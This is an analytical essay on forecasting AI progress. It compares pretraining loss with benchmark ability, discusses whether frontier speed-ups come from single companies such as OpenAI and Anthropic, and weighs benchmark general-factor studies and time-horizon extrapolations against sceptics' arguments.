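Kaplan's article on Anthropic's loss curve contains clear examples of models with the same pretraining loss but substantially different abilities. This is evidence that a low loss does not itself make a model capable. The table gives the figures as oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reports them, with ability measured on AECI, a variant of the ECI that Anthropic uses.

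| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 had practically the same pretraining loss, but o3 scored 22 points higher, a wider gap than the one between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). Pretraining loss doesn't reflect this gain because it is measured before that stage. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet also had about the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

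Loss still helps predict ability when the later training is similar. Neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4.5 was a reasoning model, and GPT-4.5 had a lower loss and scored 10 points higher. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but a poor basis for limiting AI development. A limit on loss would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning instead, which would further weaken the link between loss and ability.

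In 2026 the two measures diverged in the opposite way. OpenAI's loss began to fall about seven times faster, yet neither the ECI nor METR's combined index, the MCI, showed a break at that time. On 5 December three METR researchers suggested an explanation, which Techkoll summarises. Models differ in how much they gain from writing more output tokens before they answer, and improving this ability can raise benchmark scores while the loss hardly changes. OpenAI's models have relied on lower loss and better use of tokens to different degrees over time, and both indices let a model write as much as is useful.

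Suppose that in 2025 a company's models gained 3 points on the index from lower loss and 12 from better use of output. In 2026 they gain 10 from lower loss and 5 from better use of output. The index rises by 15 points both years, but someone who followed only the loss would see progress speed up sharply.

METR called this a possible explanation in a research note that had less review than its reports. It would be more convincing if OpenAI's 2026 models also showed a sudden jump in performance on questions they had to answer without thinking first, since lower loss should help most there. If they didn't, the faster fall in loss might come mainly from how OpenAI measured it, or from improvements that matter little for the benchmarks.

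### One company's trend or everyone's

Forecasters usually extrapolate the frontier, which is the best score any company has reached. Epoch AI found that the frontier on the ECI has risen 90% faster since April 2024, while growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024. This doesn't necessarily mean that the whole industry sped up that year, because a single company can raise the frontier.

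After METR's November report on Anthropic, the pseudonymous LessWrong writer nostalgebraist argued in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the 2024 speed-up was in OpenAI's models. These had become the frontier, so OpenAI's trend and the frontier trend were nearly identical. Progress in Anthropic's models did not change pace in 2024. It sped up in late 2025, also by a factor of about two, and Anthropic's models then became the frontier.

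Epoch's published scores can be used for a rough check:

| Company | Models compared | ECI points gained per year |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, before | GPT-3.5 (March 2022) to GPT-4o (May 2024) | 4.5 |
| OpenAI, after | GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 15 |
| Anthropic, before | Claude 2 (July 2023) to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 11.5 |
| Anthropic, after | Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 14 |

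OpenAI's pace more than tripled, while Anthropic's barely changed. The older scores are uncertain by about ten points, and different starting models would give different rates, so the table supports only this broad contrast.

This matters for extrapolation because a frontier can speed up more often than any company does. Suppose company A speeds up from 10 points a year to 18, and company B later speeds up from 12 to 26. If B leads at first, then A, then B again, the frontier speeds up twice, from 12 to 18 and then to 26. A forecaster who saw only the frontier might expect a third acceleration, although each company had sped up just once.

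nostalgebraist asks why we shouldn't conclude that Anthropic's speed-up is the same one that OpenAI had a year earlier, from reinforcement learning on a large scale. Almost nobody credited AI assistance for OpenAI's speed-up, because AI agents weren't yet good enough, but METR attributes most of Anthropic's to it. On nostalgebraist's account, the gain happens once at each company and gives no reason to expect progress to keep accelerating. One difficulty is that Claude Sonnet was already gaining points without a lower loss between June 2024 and February 2025, so Anthropic was benefiting from later training stages well before its pace changed. The explanation would need a big increase in scale in late 2025, not just the arrival of the technique.

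Outsiders can't settle this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. The published scores also allow more than one reading. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that public models alone could support a single jump at Claude Mythos with no other change, but thinks the scores of unreleased models rule that out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before also fit quite well.

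A one-off jump and a faster pace of improvement give similar results at first but very different ones later. Suppose a company's score rises 15 points a year. After six months, a one-off jump of 7.5 points and a doubling of the pace would both put the company 15 points above its starting score. After two years, the total gain would be 37.5 points with the jump and 60 with the doubled pace.

### What trend-followers and sceptics can claim

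The main argument for treating benchmark trends as evidence of general ability is that models good at one benchmark tend to be good at others. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor, a kind of overall ability score, accounted for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) found that a single factor accounted for 79% of the variation on twelve benchmarks, four of which imitate paid professional work or multi-step use of tools. The work-like tests did not form a separate group. If that holds more widely, progress on familiar tests should bring progress on economically useful tasks.

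Part of this common factor may only reflect the passing of time. Newer models are better at nearly everything, so almost any two benchmarks will correlate across models from different years. Zhu found that release date alone accounted for half of the variation in the main factor. Adjusting for date reduced the factor's share of what the benchmarks had in common from 74.5% to 59.6%, which still leaves a strong common factor. When Zhu predicted each work-like benchmark from the other tests, three factors gave slightly better predictions than one with the best-fitting statistical methods, but not with some others. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found that six benchmarks were all positively correlated with one another, but the correlation between a coding test and a hard knowledge test was only 0.04.

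These studies compare benchmarks with each other, so they support transfer from one benchmark to another. A factor calculated from computer-marked tests can't show whether models are improving at work that computers can't mark. Zhu's work-like tests are the closest to real jobs, but a model can pass a test and still produce work its customers won't accept, as when the maintainers rejected some bug fixes that had passed their tests.

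The other argument for extrapolating is that it has been more accurate than the alternatives. On AI questions, superforecasters expected less change than the experts did and were less accurate. In early 2026 several writers on LessWrong expected the horizon's growth to return to its old rate within a year or two, because they thought the rapid increase in reinforcement learning would run into the limits of available computing power. By November growth hadn't slowed. Mowshowitz notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected AI research to speed up by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, while METR's central estimate for Anthropic was about 2. Forecasts that extended recent trends were also too low in most of these cases, but by less.

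This record contains fewer independent successes than it seems to. The eight models that beat the old trend line all came after the spread of reinforcement learning, so they are closer to one surprise than to eight. A sceptic could also fairly object that most of the successes concern questions about benchmarks. A forecaster who was right about the time horizon has shown skill at predicting that measure, which may not extend to predicting AI ability in general.

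Extrapolating the trend still supports fairly strong predictions about software tasks that a computer can mark. A month of human work is 167 hours, about two doublings beyond a work week. If the length of tasks AI can complete keeps doubling every 3.6 months, as it has recently, AI would reach month-long tasks in mid-2027. Even at the original rate of one doubling every 207 days, it would reach them around the start of 2028. Kwa and colleagues projected mid-2028 to mid-2031 by extending the original trend, so AI would now reach this milestone earlier than they projected even without continued fast growth.

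For other work, the forecast depends much more on assumptions. If AI's horizon on some kind of work is 100 times shorter, it is now about 24 minutes and must double 8.7 times to reach a month. That would take two and a half years at the recent rate or almost five at the original one, and longer if AI improves more slowly at work that is hard to check. Trend-followers who give a single date for AI doing most jobs assume a rate that nobody has measured for most jobs.

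Half of the passing fixes would be rejected and no AI-designed evaluation was useful, so sceptics can claim that current scores overstate what AI can do in practice. But a gap at one date doesn't show that AI won't close it. In early 2025 AI slowed experienced developers down, and within about a year it was probably speeding them up. To argue that the trend won't carry over, sceptics need evidence that progress on judgement is slower. The most direct test would be to give METR's November tasks, unchanged, to the models of 2027.
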